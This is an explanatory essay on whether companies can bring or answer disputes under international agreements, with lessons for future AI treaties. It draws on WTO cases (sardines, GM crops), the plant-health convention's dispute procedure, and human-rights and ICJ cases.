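# Should companies be parties to disputes under international AI agreements?

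## What does it mean to be a party to a dispute under an international agreement?

States make international agreements with one another, and most of these agreements let only states complain about violations. But companies carry out much of the conduct that the agreements govern. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a strong example of this mismatch. Chesterman (2025) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked by Stanford University's AI Index. If governments agree to limit how developers train or use AI systems, they will have to settle who may bring a dispute under the agreement, and against whom. This problem has a long history in international law, mostly in fields far removed from computing.

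In 1989 the European Communities, the predecessor of today's European Union, adopted a regulation that allowed only one species to be sold as preserved sardines. This was *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in the eastern North Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Peru exports a Pacific relative, *Sardinops sagax*, and the regulation barred its exporters from using the word "sardines" in any form. Horn and Weiler (2005), in *European Communities-Trade Description of Sardines*, point out that this would obviously make the product harder to sell. The regulation broke a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement, but the exporters who bore the loss could not bring a case themselves, because only member governments can file complaints under WTO rules. They depended on Peru to bring the case, which it did.

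### Signing, being bound, complaining and answering

Lawyers use the word "party" both for a state that has accepted a treaty and for a side in a dispute, which causes much confusion. It helps to ask separately whether a state or company has signed the treaty, whether the treaty binds it, whether it has standing, and whether it is answerable. Standing is the right to bring a complaint in its own name before a given body. Being answerable means that someone else can make it respond to a complaint there.

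A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it has only a weak duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and that duty ends if the state makes clear that it will not join. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on greenhouse-gas emissions, in 1998 but never ratified it, so the emission limit negotiated for the United States never became legally binding.

A state can also accept a treaty fully and still be out of reach of the court that hears disputes about it. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) never signed the Genocide Convention but acceded to it later, which binds a state just as firmly. On joining, it entered a reservation, a statement that excludes part of a treaty, against Article IX, the clause that sends disputes to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states. In March 2025 Sudan sued the UAE there. The Oxford Human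 Rights Hub's *A Manifest Lack of Justice* describes the claim: Sudan alleged that the UAE had supported a militia, the Rapid Support Forces, in its acts against the Masalit people of West Darfur. Two months later the Court removed the case from its docket for manifest lack of jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice (2025) added that states must comply with the Convention whether or not they have accepted its jurisdiction. The UAE was therefore bound and, before that court, not answerable. (Reservations work in both directions, so the UAE could not have used Article IX against Sudan either.)

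A company can have standing under an international agreement without signing it or having obligations under it. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Google LLC and Others v. Russia* (2025), four Google companies challenged penalties that Russian courts had imposed on them, partly for refusing to remove political videos and war reporting from YouTube. One fine was about 87 million euros, which Google LLC said was more than a hundred times its own revenue in Russia. The Court found violations of freedom of expression and of the right to a fair hearing. Companies cannot sign the European Convention on Human Rights, and it places no duties on them. Google LLC is a Delaware company, and the United States is not a party to the Convention, so the company had standing that its own government lacked.

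The same case shows that a state can be answerable under a treaty it has left. Russia ceased to be a party on 16 September 2022, but the Court still took jurisdiction because the events happened before then. *Russische dwangmaatregelen tegen videowebsite Youtube* (2026), a Dutch law report, reprints the passage on this point.

### Roles and stages

Peru was the claimant in the sardines case ("complainant" in WTO terms) and the EC was the respondent. Canada, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, the United States and Venezuela took part as third parties before the panel, which rules first on a WTO dispute and usually has three members. A WTO member can be a third party if it has a substantial interest in the dispute and gives notice of that interest. It may file written submissions and speak at hearings, but it cannot appeal. When the EC appealed, Colombia filed no written submission and asked only to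 attend the hearing. The Appellate Body, which heard WTO appeals at the time, admitted Colombia as a passive observer, although the EC objected to that status.

The Appellate Body also received two unsolicited briefs, one from a private individual and one from Morocco. Peru wanted both rejected. The WTO's *European Communities* (2002), the appeal report in the case, explains that the Appellate Body had the authority to accept such *amicus curiae* (friend of the court) briefs but no duty to consider them, whereas it had to consider what the parties and third parties filed. It accepted the individual's brief and dismissed it in one sentence as being of no assistance. Morocco's brief did only slightly better, because most of it was factual, including material on Morocco's fishing and canning industries, and WTO appeals deal only with law. A Peruvian canning company that submitted a brief would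 have had the same status as the private individual.

The ICJ has similar roles. A state may ask to intervene if the decision could affect its legal interests. It has a right to intervene when the Court is interpreting a treaty it has joined, and if it does, the interpretation binds it too. The Court can request information from public international organizations. There is no equivalent provision for companies, though the Court may appoint any body it chooses to carry out an enquiry or give an expert opinion.

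Disputes usually begin with consultation, in which the two sides talk without an outsider. If that fails, many treaties offer mediation or conciliation. A mediator helps the sides bargain, and a conciliator normally also proposes terms, which either side can refuse. A court, panel or arbitral tribunal may then make a binding ruling, which may be followed by a remedy. Some treaties have no binding stage, so a dispute can end with a report that the losing side is free to ignore.

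The sardines dispute went through these stages without mediation, at least on the record in USTR's *Trade Description of Sardines*, a case summary from the US trade representative's office:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 March 2001 | Peru requests consultations |
| 24 July 2001 | WTO members establish a panel |
| 29 May 2002 | The panel finds against the EC |
| 28 June 2002 | The EC appeals |
| 26 September 2002 | The Appellate Body upholds the main finding |
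| 23 October 2002 | WTO members adopt both reports |
| 1 July 2003 | Extended deadline for the EC to comply |
| 25 July 2003 | Peru and the EC report an agreed solution |

The claimant won, but the case took 28 months from first request to settlement. The remedy was a recommendation that the EC bring its regulation into line, with no money for the sales that exporters had already lost. WTO remedies generally apply only to the future. General international law provides for broader remedies in principle. According to the *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection with commentaries* (2006) of the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, a state that wrongfully injures a foreign national must stop and make full reparation by restoring the earlier position, paying compensation or giving some other satisfaction.

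### Why the default is a state

Article 34(1) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice reads: "Only states may be parties in cases before the Court." *The Court at a glance*, the Court's public leaflet, explains that the Court can neither take applications from corporations nor give them legal advice. It adds that the only exception is for a state to take up the case of its national, in which case the dispute becomes one between states.

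This is espousal, a government's decision to bring the complaint of its citizen or company as the state's own. The older legal name is diplomatic protection. The theory goes back to the Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, who wrote in 1758 that whoever ill-treats a citizen indirectly injures the state. In 1924 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, held that a state which takes up such a case is in reality asserting its own right. The International Law Commission calls this a fiction and an exaggeration, because the victim must keep the same nationality from the injury until the claim, which would not matter if the injury were truly the state's. The victim must normally also have tried the courts of the offending country first. Neither condition applies to WTO complaints, since the members owe their trade obligations directly to one another, but the exporter depends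 on its government in the same way.

Because of this fiction, a company can be left without a claim, since the right belongs to the state and the state may choose not to use it. In the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970), Belgium claimed against Spain for Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company that, on Belgium's account, the Spanish authorities had ruined. The Court rejected the claim, by 15 votes to 1 according to *Barcelona Traction* (2017), a journal note on the judgment. The right to claim for the company belonged to Canada, which had dropped the matter. The Court described the state as "the sole judge" of whether to grant protection, how far and for how long, and accepted that political reasons unrelated to the case may decide the matter. Injured people or companies who think their government has done too little have no remedy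 in international law. By the same logic, if a foreign government wronged an AI developer incorporated in Delaware, the US government would decide whether to claim, no matter how many of the investors lived elsewhere.

The International Law Commission tried to soften this with non-binding recommendations that states give due consideration to protecting their nationals, especially after a significant injury, and pass on to them any compensation obtained, less reasonable deductions. The Commission also found some support in national laws and court decisions for a limited duty to protect victims of serious human-rights violations, but that would do little for a company that has lost a market.

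If only states can be parties to a dispute, a claim over damage done by a company has to be brought against a state. But a private firm's acts are generally not the acts of its home state. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, they become so in a few situations, chiefly when the state directs or controls the conduct, has given the firm governmental powers, or later adopts the conduct as its own. Otherwise the claimant has to show that the state broke a duty of its own, often the duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop people on its territory from seriously harming other states.

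The classic example is the dispute over a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The United States brought a claim against Canada. In decisions of 1938 and 1941, an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible, awarded damages and set operating limits for the smelter. The ICJ similarly accepted in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters.

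On this basis, a complaint about a developer that trained a forbidden model would depend largely on what the developer's government knew and did. A government with sound laws and honest inspectors might not have breached the treaty, even though the developer had plainly trained a model that the treaty forbids. Treaty drafters can avoid that outcome by making each state responsible for its developers' violations even if it tried to prevent them, but governments may be reluctant to accept such a strict duty for firms they do not run.

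Investment treaties and human-rights treaties departed from this default during the twentieth century. Investment treaties let foreign investors bring their own claims against a host government through investor–state arbitration, and human-rights treaties let private persons complain directly about governments. The Google case shows the difference this makes. Ireland, where one of the four companies was incorporated, had a right to intervene but chose not to, and the European Court of Human Rights still gave judgment. If espousal had been the only route, the Irish company would have needed Ireland to bring its case, and the Russian company could have turned only to Russia. The two Delaware companies would have needed the United States, which cannot sue under the convention because it has not joined it.

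The United Nations has moved less toward direct private participation. Chesterman describes international organizations like it as often ill-suited to such participation and often vehemently opposed to it. He points to the General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, a non-binding text from March 2024. It calls on states and, "where applicable, other stakeholders" to avoid AI systems that pose undue risks to human rights, but only encourages the private sector to obey the law.

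### Standards and obligations

The EC lost the sardines case over a voluntary standard that did not itself bind any government. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a food-standards body of two UN agencies, adopted the standard for preserved sardines in 1978. It covers 21 species, reserves the name "sardines" on its own for *Sardina pilchardus*, and lets sellers of the others use "X sardines", where X is a country, a region, the species or its common name.

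The promise was in a treaty, the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Article 2.4 requires members to base their technical regulations, which are product rules that sellers must obey, on relevant international standards, unless a standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective. Peru had to prove that the Codex standard was effective and appropriate, and the Appellate Body held that it had. The EC also argued that the article could not apply to a regulation older than the agreement, but the Appellate Body disagreed. According to a summary of the ruling by InforMEA, a UN-backed portal on environmental treaties, a standard counts even if the body that issued it did not adopt it by consensus. A government's law can therefore be judged against a standard that the government opposed. The SPS Agreement, which covers food-safety, animal-health and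 plant-health measures, also refers to outside standards.

Similar drafting in an AI safety agreement could make a voluntary standard for testing models binding on states, so that one government could bring a case against another over it. A developer that skipped the tests would breach the treaty only if the treaty imposed obligations on companies directly, though the developer might well be breaking its own country's law.

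### Two questions

A company could be a party to a dispute under an AI agreement in two ways. It could bring a complaint, for instance when a government shuts it out of a market in breach of the agreement, or others could bring a complaint against it, for instance when it trains a system that the agreement forbids. A treaty can allow one without the other. For example, Google could bring a case against Russia at the European Court of Human Rights, but the court doesn't hear cases against companies.

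## How are plant-health disputes settled when only states may bring them?

The International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC) is a treaty to stop plant pests and diseases from spreading between countries. It has more than 180 members, called contracting parties, and nearly all are states, though the European Union is also a member. The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) hosts the treaty's Secretariat in Rome. A government may restrict or ban imports of plants and plant products to keep a pest out, but it needs a technical justification. The exporting country's government inspects shipments and certifies that they meet the importer's rules. The members meet every year as the Commission on Phytosanitary Measures, which adopts international standards. One of these covers wooden pallets and crates, which must carry a stamp showing that they have been treated against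 pests.

Companies grow, treat, pack and ship most of what the treaty covers, but only governments can bring a dispute under it. Suppose a country bans mangoes from its neighbour because it fears a fruit fly. An exporter there has trial results showing that a hot-water dip kills the fly's eggs and larvae, so it thinks the ban has no basis. The treaty has a procedure for technical disagreements like this, but the exporter would need its government to start it.

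### What Article XIII provides

The procedure is based on Article XIII of the treaty's 1997 text, which the IPPC Secretariat's *Sixteenth Session of the Commission on Phytosanitary Measures* (2022) reprints along with the current rules. The article covers any dispute about how to interpret or apply the treaty, especially complaints about the basis for an import ban or restriction. The governments concerned must first consult each other. If that fails, one or more of them may ask FAO's Director-General to appoint a committee of experts. The committee considers the evidence the governments submit and reports on the technical aspects of the dispute.

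The committee's recommendations are not binding. The governments promise only to use them as the basis for reconsidering the matter. The committee could report that hot water kills the fly, and the importing country could still keep the ban after another round of talks. The governments share the experts' expenses, whatever the result.

Article XIII also leaves the procedures in trade agreements untouched, so the exporting country can take the same ban to the WTO. The body that handles the trade dispute can then ask for the committee's report.

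The members adopted their first detailed procedures in 1999, and a statement from that period specified that "only contracting parties" could initiate a dispute. This is still the case, although the current rules do not state it. They refer to "any disputing party", which on its own could describe a company, but they take their authority from Article XIII, which allows only contracting parties to request a committee.

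Respondents must also be states. If an exporter ships infested fruit, the importing country cannot bring the exporter before an expert committee, but it can refuse the shipment under its own law or complain that the exporting government certified fruit it should have rejected.

### From a request to a report

The current rules, which the commission adopted in April 2022, recommend that governments start with informal talks, without the Secretariat or any other outsider. A government that wants formal consultation writes to the Secretariat, naming the measure it objects to and the legal basis of its complaint. The other government has 15 days from receiving the request to reply, and 30 days from receiving it to begin talks, unless the two agree otherwise. If it misses a deadline, the complaining government may try another method, but the rules set no penalty for failing to reply.

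The other methods include mediation and "good offices", in which a respected outsider encourages the governments to talk but takes no part in discussing the substance of the dispute. Governments can also agree to binding arbitration, either for a single dispute or through a supplementary agreement that binds only its members. If they cannot agree on a method, the complaining government may choose the expert committee, which the rules class as a form of conciliation.

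To request a committee, a government must summarize the consultations so far and attach draft terms of reference. The terms set out the questions for the committee and how it will work, including the language and place of the hearings, the timetable, the form of the evidence and the confidentiality of the report. The two governments negotiate the final version, and both must sign it.

The committee has five members. Each side chooses one, and the FAO Director-General appoints three independent experts proposed by the Secretariat. These three need a relevant scientific background and must have no financial or personal interest in the outcome. They cannot be citizens of the disputing states unless all those states agree. If a developing country in the dispute asks, at least one nominee must come from a developing country. A government can oppose a nominee only for compelling reasons, so it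 cannot easily delay the process by rejecting one nominee after another.

In the mango dispute, an entomologist who works for the exporter could not be one of the three independent experts, because she would have a financial interest. If she is a citizen of the exporting country, that would normally rule her out too. Her government might still be able to choose her as its own member, because the selection criteria are for the independent experts. But all five members serve in a personal capacity, and she could not take instructions from the company or the government. This is a little odd, since Article XIII calls the members chosen by governments their "representatives".

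The committee deliberates in confidence, and everyone must keep the governments' communications with it confidential. On a strict reading, the exporting government could not show its own mango industry the importing government's filings, even if the industry was best placed to answer them.

The committee tries to reach consensus and records any dissenting views. The Secretariat and FAO's lawyers review its draft. An oversight body then checks that the committee followed the rules, and the Director-General sends the signed report to the two governments. The commission receives an account of the proceedings and the outcome. Whether the exporter can read the full report depends on what the governments agreed about confidentiality.

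The governments split the costs equally, including those of the Secretariat and the oversight body. If a developed country brings a case against a developing one, the rules encourage the developed country to pay all or part of the costs. They do not encourage this when the developing country brings the case, which is the more likely situation for a mango exporter. When the commission adopted the rules, a few members asked for a simpler process that would give smaller countries better access, since a WTO case takes so many resources.

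### Where one government can stop or narrow the process

| Point in the process | If one government refuses | What this means for the exporter |
|---|---|---|
| Formal consultation | The complaining government must try another method | It loses time while the ban stays in force |
| Terms of reference | No committee can form | No independent expert looks at its trial results |
| Nominations by outside organizations | Only contracting parties and regional plant-protection organizations can nominate experts | Its trade association cannot nominate a specialist |
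| Observers | Nobody may observe | It cannot attend the meetings |
| Information from outside sources | The committee cannot seek it | Its data reach the committee only through a government |
| Acting on the recommendations | The measure can stay in place | It may still be shut out after a favourable report |

The terms of reference matter most because they give the respondent a veto that is not in the treaty. Article XIII lets one government request a committee on its own, but under the 2022 rules there is no committee unless the governments agree on the terms. A footnote in the draft of those rules, the IPPC Secretariat's *IPPC Dispute Settlement Procedures* (2022), traces this provision to the 2001 procedures. A note to a later diagram of the process, in the IPPC Secretariat's *IPPC Dispute Settlement Procedures* (2024), also states that the process "cannot proceed" without agreement on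 process and roles.

A government that does not want its mango ban examined could therefore refuse to agree on the timetable or the wording of the question. It would be ignoring its duty to take part in good faith, but the rules appoint nobody to decide whether it has broken that duty.

If the exporter had standing, it could file a request in its own name, but the importing government could still block the process by refusing to sign the terms of reference. An AI agreement that let developers file complaints but kept the same rule would let the respondent block those complaints.

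The limit on outside information also matters because exporters often know a great deal about their own treatments and shipping conditions. The committee needs written consent from the disputing governments before it can ask a company or laboratory for information. The exporting government can get around this by submitting the company's data itself, but then it decides what to include. In the sardines case, a private individual could at least send the WTO's Appellate Body a brief without asking either government, although the brief did not help him.

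Observers may attend if the governments and the committee's chairperson agree to admit them, but they cannot take part if the governments fail to agree on how observers should behave. An exporter could then hear its own trial results discussed without being able to correct a mistake.

The draft of the 2022 rules would have let the Secretariat invite other organizations to nominate experts without first asking the disputing governments. COSAVE, a plant-health organization of South American states, proposed changing that clause in its paper *IPPC Dispute Settlement Procedures revision* (2022). The final text allows such invitations only if the disputing governments agree. A mango growers' federation can still suggest a name to its own government, which can nominate whoever it likes.

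Canada, Mexico and the United States also have a regional procedure for plant-health disputes between their governments, through the North American Plant Protection Organization. Under the IPPC's rules, such regional organizations can offer technical support or help with consultations only if the disputing governments agree.

### Use and oversight

There is no sign that governments have used the procedure much. The IPPC's web page *Dispute avoidance and settlement* lists forms, procedures, a survey and meeting reports, but no cases. The history of the bodies meant to oversee disputes also suggests low demand.

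A subsidiary body on dispute settlement drafted a manual in 2006, drawing on the procedures of 1999 and 2001. According to the IPPC Secretariat, nobody formally submitted the manual to the commission, even for information. The commission nevertheless repealed it in 2022. The Secretariat used to keep a roster of experts but found that it was hard to maintain and soon went out of date. Under the present rules, the Secretariat calls for experts when a case needs them.

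The subsidiary body held its eighth meeting in 2012. In 2017 the commission dissolved it and gave its work to a committee that helps countries implement the treaty. That committee planned a sub-group on disputes, but a long call for experts drew too few nominations, and the committee put the work on hold in November 2019. If many governments had expected to bring cases, more of them would presumably have nominated someone.

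In 2022 the commission temporarily moved oversight to its bureau, a small group of officials from different regions that manages business between the yearly sessions. In 2023 it approved an oversight body of three bureau members and made the IPPC's secretary the first point of contact for disputes. Under the IPPC Secretariat's draft terms of reference, the three members would meet only when there was a case and serve only while it lasted. They would also have to be free of any conflict of interest, which matters because their own countries may be in dispute. The agenda in IPPC's *CPM-18 Report* (2024) shows that the draft came before the commission in April 2024.

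Recent agendas show no sign of a revival. The IPPC Secretariat's *Report of the Twentieth session of the Commission on Phytosanitary Measures* (2026), which covers the March 2026 session, lists no item on disputes. The bureau's agendas in the Secretariat's *Report of the CPM bureau meeting, 22-24 & 30 October 2025* (2025) and *Report of the CPM bureau meeting, 4-6 and 13 March 2026* (2026) don't list one either.

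This is weak evidence, because a dispute could appear under another heading. But the Secretariat must report the outcome of every expert committee to the commission, so a completed case would probably have been visible. Consultations are harder to trace, because informal ones need not involve the Secretariat and it reports on formal ones only to the oversight body.

### Reasons for the design

Plant-health disputes often depend on biological questions, such as whether an insect can survive a sea voyage or breed in a colder climate. Plant scientists can answer these better than diplomats or judges, so the 2022 rules focus on the technical aspects of disputes and encourage governments to settle them at a technical level. National plant-protection authorities also hold much of the relevant evidence because they survey for pests and inspect shipments, which is a decent argument for having governments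 at the centre of the process.

The technical focus of these disputes is a poor argument for letting governments keep evidence out. To find out whether hot water kills the fly, the committee should be able to question whoever ran the trials, and the government opposing the exporter should not be able to prevent it. A treaty could let only states bring disputes and still let its experts consult companies freely.

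The technical focus does not keep politics out either. The draft rules included a warning that compromise becomes less likely once political aspects enter the consultations. COSAVE proposed changing this passage too, and the final text omits the warning. A government whose mango growers benefit from the ban has a reason to delay, whatever its scientists think, and can do so by withholding agreement on the terms of reference.

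The rules also say that governments should not treat use of the process as a contentious act, so that a country can question a neighbour's ban without damaging relations. According to the draft's footnotes, this provision comes from the WTO's dispute rules, which lead to binding rulings. The same provision can therefore be used in a procedure that is binding and does not let each side refuse the terms.

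The IPPC system may resolve some disputes before anyone asks for an expert committee. According to the 2022 rules, clarifying the problem is often helpful, particularly when one government has misunderstood the other's intent. An exporter may get its market back after a phone call between two plant-health officials, and nobody outside would know that there had been a dispute. But successful talks don't show that the committee is useful, except perhaps as a threat, and the threat is weak because the respondent can block the committee.

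The IPPC system is easiest to defend as a complement to the WTO, since it offers technical advice and a government that wants a legal ruling can go elsewhere. Governments do raise plant-health problems at the WTO. *Trade concerns rise again at WTO meeting* (Food Safety News, 2026) reports that the WTO committee on food safety and animal and plant health discussed 79 trade concerns in June 2026, up from 76 in March and 71 the previous November. These figures cover all three fields, and raising a concern is a much smaller step than filing a case. Still, they show that governments have many complaints and are willing to raise them in front of other governments, which makes it harder to attribute the light use of the IPPC system to a lack of disputes.

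Some plant-health complaints also become WTO cases, including South Africa's against the EU over citrus. But a WTO case does not guarantee a remedy. Costa Rica challenged Panama's restrictions on products including strawberries, pineapples, bananas and plantains. In December 2024 a WTO panel found that the restrictions broke the SPS Agreement and limited trade more than necessary, since Costa Rica had proposed reasonable alternatives. Panama appealed the following month. Trade Law Daily reported that this effectively ended the dispute because the WTO no longer has a functioning Appellate Body. Costa Rica's pineapple growers had no final ruling to rely on, even though their government was willing to file and won before the panel.

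## How are food-safety and animal-health disputes settled?

The SPS Agreement, which Panama broke with its plant-health restrictions, also covers food safety and animal health. It applies, for example, to a limit on pesticide residues in grapes or a ban on poultry from a country with bird flu. As under the IPPC, only governments can file complaints. But at the WTO, a government accused of breaking the agreement cannot prevent the case from starting, and a panel's ruling binds that government once WTO members adopt the report.

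### How outside standards enter the agreement

The WTO leaves food and veterinary standards to other bodies. For food safety, the SPS Agreement refers to the standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which adopted the sardine standard. For plant health it refers to those of the IPPC, and for animal health to those of the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), an intergovernmental body in Paris. None of the three bodies requires governments to follow its standards, but Article 3 of the SPS Agreement, reproduced in FAO's *Introducing the WTO SPS and TBT Agreements*, gives the standards legal weight.

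Suppose Codex allows two milligrams of a fungicide per kilogram of grapes. If an importing country adopts the same limit, a panel must presume that the limit complies with the agreement unless a complaining government shows otherwise. If the country sets the limit at 0.1 milligrams, it loses that presumption, but the limit may still comply because members can choose more protection than the standard provides. The country then needs a risk assessment, which for a residue means evaluating the potential harm to people who eat the grapes. For a pest or an animal disease, the assessment covers how likely it is to enter and spread, and the biological and economic damage that could follow.

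The Appellate Body worked out much of this in 1998, in a case the United States and Canada brought against an EC ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. Codex had adopted residue limits for some of the hormones by 33 votes to 29. The Appellate Body held that departing from a standard does not by itself put the burden of proof on the importing government. It also accepted that a government may rely on a respectable minority of scientists. But the EC lost because its studies dealt with the hormones' dangers in general and not with residues in meat.

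Article 5.7 lets a government adopt a provisional measure when the evidence is too thin for a risk assessment. The government must base the measure on the information it has, seek better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. Scientific disagreement alone does not make the evidence too thin. In the hormones case, the Appellate Body said Article 5.7 reflects the precautionary principle, the idea that governments need not wait for full scientific certainty before guarding against serious harm. It added that panels should bear in mind that responsible governments commonly act cautiously when damage to health could be irreversible. A later WTO panel quoted this passage but took no position on whether precaution is a general principle of international law. A similar clause in an AI agreement could let a government keep a model off its market while tests for a suspected danger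 were still immature, provided the government worked to improve them.

### Complaints short of a case

Codex has no dispute procedure, so it cannot rule on a government's complaint that a neighbour has ignored a Codex limit. Trade associations can attend and speak at Codex meetings as observers, so an industry can take part more openly in writing a standard than in a later dispute about it.

WOAH offers mediation under its *Terrestrial Animal Health Code*, but both governments must consent. They agree on the experts and the terms of reference, and they pay WOAH's expenses. The experts can ask either government for more data, and WOAH's Director General sends their confidential report to both governments. The process is similar to the IPPC's expert committee, except that WOAH presents its procedure as voluntary from the start. A meat exporter has no formal role in the mediation.

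WTO members also meet in the SPS Committee, where governments raised those 79 trade concerns in June 2026. One government describes the problem, the other replies, and other members may support either side. A government can raise the same concern at meeting after meeting. The committee doesn't rule on it, but an importing government may find it embarrassing to keep defending a weak ban in front of other members.

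Article 12.2 of the agreement requires the committee to encourage talks on specific problems. In 2014 the committee adopted a procedure that lets a government ask another for confidential talks, facilitated by the committee's chairperson or someone else (WTO, 2021).

| Procedure | Can the other government refuse? | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | No procedure exists | None |
| WOAH mediation | Yes | Confidential, non-binding expert report |
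| Trade concern in the SPS Committee | No, but its answer may be empty | Public record of the exchange |
| Talks under Article 12.2 | Yes | Whatever the two governments agree |
| WTO dispute | It can delay the panel once | Ruling that binds after adoption |

### A WTO case from consultations to retaliation

Between October 1998 and May 2004 the European Communities approved almost no genetically modified (GM) crops. Companies such as Monsanto, Syngenta and Pioneer had to apply for each product separately, and a group of European governments had said they would delay approvals until stricter labelling and tracing rules took effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2010), a briefing for the US Congress, puts the backlog at 22 products in January 2004. US maize exports to the EU had averaged about $300 million a year before the moratorium and fell to less than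 a tenth of that. The EU had approved one GM maize variety, but American farmers also grew unapproved varieties, which were hard to keep separate in shipments.

The United States and Canada requested consultations in May 2003, and Argentina did so a day later. Under WTO rules, a claimant can normally ask for a panel if talks have not settled the dispute within 60 days. The request goes to the Dispute Settlement Body, which includes all WTO members. The respondent can block the first request, but at the second, the members establish the panel unless all of them, including the claimant, agree not to.

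In this case the delay was short. According to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the three governments asked for a panel on 7 August 2003, and the members deferred the request on 18 August and established a single panel for all three complaints on 29 August. The rule is still in use. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on additional US duties in November 2026. Brazil can overcome the objection by asking again.

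The two sides then try to agree on who will sit on the panel. If they fail, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose, as the claimants did here. He appointed the members in March 2004, six months after the panel was set up.

A panel in a scientific dispute should consult experts, whom it chooses after hearing from the parties. It can also seek information from other sources without the respondent's consent, which the IPPC's experts cannot do. The biotech panel took advice from scientists and requested material on the meaning of technical terms from seven international organizations, including Codex, the IPPC Secretariat and the animal-health body.

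The panel's powers over companies were much weaker. Howse and Horn (2009), in a study of the case, point out that the industry held much of the knowledge needed to judge the risks of its products and had an interest in playing those risks down. Yet the panel could not summon company witnesses or require companies to disclose information. A domestic court or regulator might have been able to do both. The companies could therefore supply helpful evidence through the claimant governments, but the EC could not question them at the hearing.

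The companies could also deny that the case was theirs. The panel sent its interim report confidentially to the governments in February 2006. Within days EuropaBio (2006), the European biotechnology industry's association, commented on the findings as reported in the news and stressed that the industry had not brought the complaint. This was formally correct, although Howse and Horn describe the industry as very much behind the use of trade litigation to open markets for GM crops.

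The panel published its final report in September 2006, 37 months after its establishment. WTO rules set a target of six months. The parties had repeatedly asked for more time, and choosing the experts added to the delay.

Either side could then have appealed on points of law, but neither did. The members adopted the report in November 2006. Adoption is automatic unless a side appeals or every member objects. The EC and the three claimants agreed on 12 months for compliance and later extended the deadline.

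If a claimant thinks a respondent has still not complied, it can ask a panel to decide. It can also request permission to retaliate, usually through extra tariffs worth about as much as the trade it has lost. The respondent can challenge the amount in arbitration. The United States requested permission in January 2008, the EC objected, and in February the two asked the arbitrator to suspend the arbitration. Only the United States can restart it, so Monsanto could not have done so even if it thought the EC was still delaying its applications.

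Retaliation would not have paid the seed companies anyway, because tariff revenue goes to the government that collects it. It can also take business from companies on the other side that had nothing to do with the disputed policy. After the EC kept its ban on hormone-treated beef, the United States put 100% tariffs on a list of European goods in 1999, including Roquefort cheese.

### What the panel found in the biotech case

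The EC denied having a moratorium, but the panel found that one had existed from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delay in approval procedures, contrary to Article 8 and Annex C of the SPS Agreement. The panel rejected the claimants' argument that the moratorium needed a risk assessment. According to InforMEA's summary, the panel reasoned that a general decision to delay approvals was not itself an SPS measure, because it did not serve to achieve the EC's chosen level of protection.

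The panel then examined 27 product applications individually and found undue delay in 24 of them. It rejected the claimants' other arguments about these applications. It did not decide whether the products were safe, and it did not order the EC to approve any of them. A company whose application had stalled for years gained, at most, a finding that the EC should have reached a decision sooner.

The claimants did better against national bans on products that the EC had already approved. Six governments had banned or restricted seven products:

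| Product | Developer at the time | Countries with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Bt-176 maize | Ciba-Geigy | Austria, Germany, Luxembourg |
| MON810 maize | Monsanto | Austria, Italy |
| T25 maize | AgrEvo | Austria, Italy |
| Bt-11 maize | Novartis | Italy |
| MON809 maize | Pioneer | Italy |
| MS1/RF1 oilseed rape | Plant Genetic Systems | France |
| Topas 19/2 oilseed rape | AgrEvo | France, Greece |

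All these bans broke the agreement, because none rested on a risk assessment as the agreement defines it. The governments could not rely on Article 5.7 either, because the EC's own regulators had already assessed the products and so the panel saw no lack of evidence. Howse and Horn think the panel could have been more sensitive to weaknesses in those assessments, since some governments had seriously re-examined the science. They concede that deferring to those governments would have been difficult in this case, because the EC's lawyers would have had to attack their own colleagues' work.

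### What the applicant companies gained

Approvals resumed in May 2004, a year after the complaint, when the EU cleared Syngenta's Bt-11 maize for human consumption. The Congressional Research Service also lists approvals of a Monsanto maize for food and feed, a Pioneer maize for feed and 17 maize seed strains derived from MON810. It is unclear how much the case contributed, because the governments blocking approvals had said they would stop once the EU had new labelling and tracing rules, which it adopted in 2003. The threat of a ruling may have led those governments to act sooner.

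The EU still rarely allowed GM crops to be grown. In 2010, it approved a starch potato called Amflora, only the second GM variety in 12 years that it had approved for cultivation.

Canada settled with the EU in July 2009 and Argentina followed in March 2010. Both ended their cases in exchange for twice-yearly meetings where officials would discuss pending applications and other trade problems. In the European Commission's *Commission Press Release (IP/09/1142), 15 July 2009* (2009), the EU's trade commissioner welcomed the Canadian settlement as a sign that "this type of dialogue works". BIO (2009), the US biotechnology industry's association, acknowledged that Canadian canola growers had gained some access, but it counted 70 products awaiting approval, up from 40 a year earlier.

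Pioneer's application to grow its 1507 maize in the EU was held up for years. The EU's food-safety authority gave a favourable opinion in 2005. ISAAA's *Documented Delays in EU Approval of GM Products* (2012) cites figures from EuropaBio, an industry group, that the European Commission took 1,452 days to schedule a committee vote it should have scheduled within three months. In 2012 the application was still waiting for its next vote. The figures come from the industry, but the outcome of a court case is consistent with them. Pioneer sued the Commission under EU law in 2010, and Inf'OGM, a French group critical of GM crops, reports that the EU's court found the Commission at fault but imposed no penalty. Two months after the ruling, the Commission sent the member governments a proposal to authorize the maize.

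A proposal still has to go through further steps before it becomes an authorization. But in the EU court, Pioneer chose when to sue and got a ruling on its own application, neither of which it could have done at the WTO.

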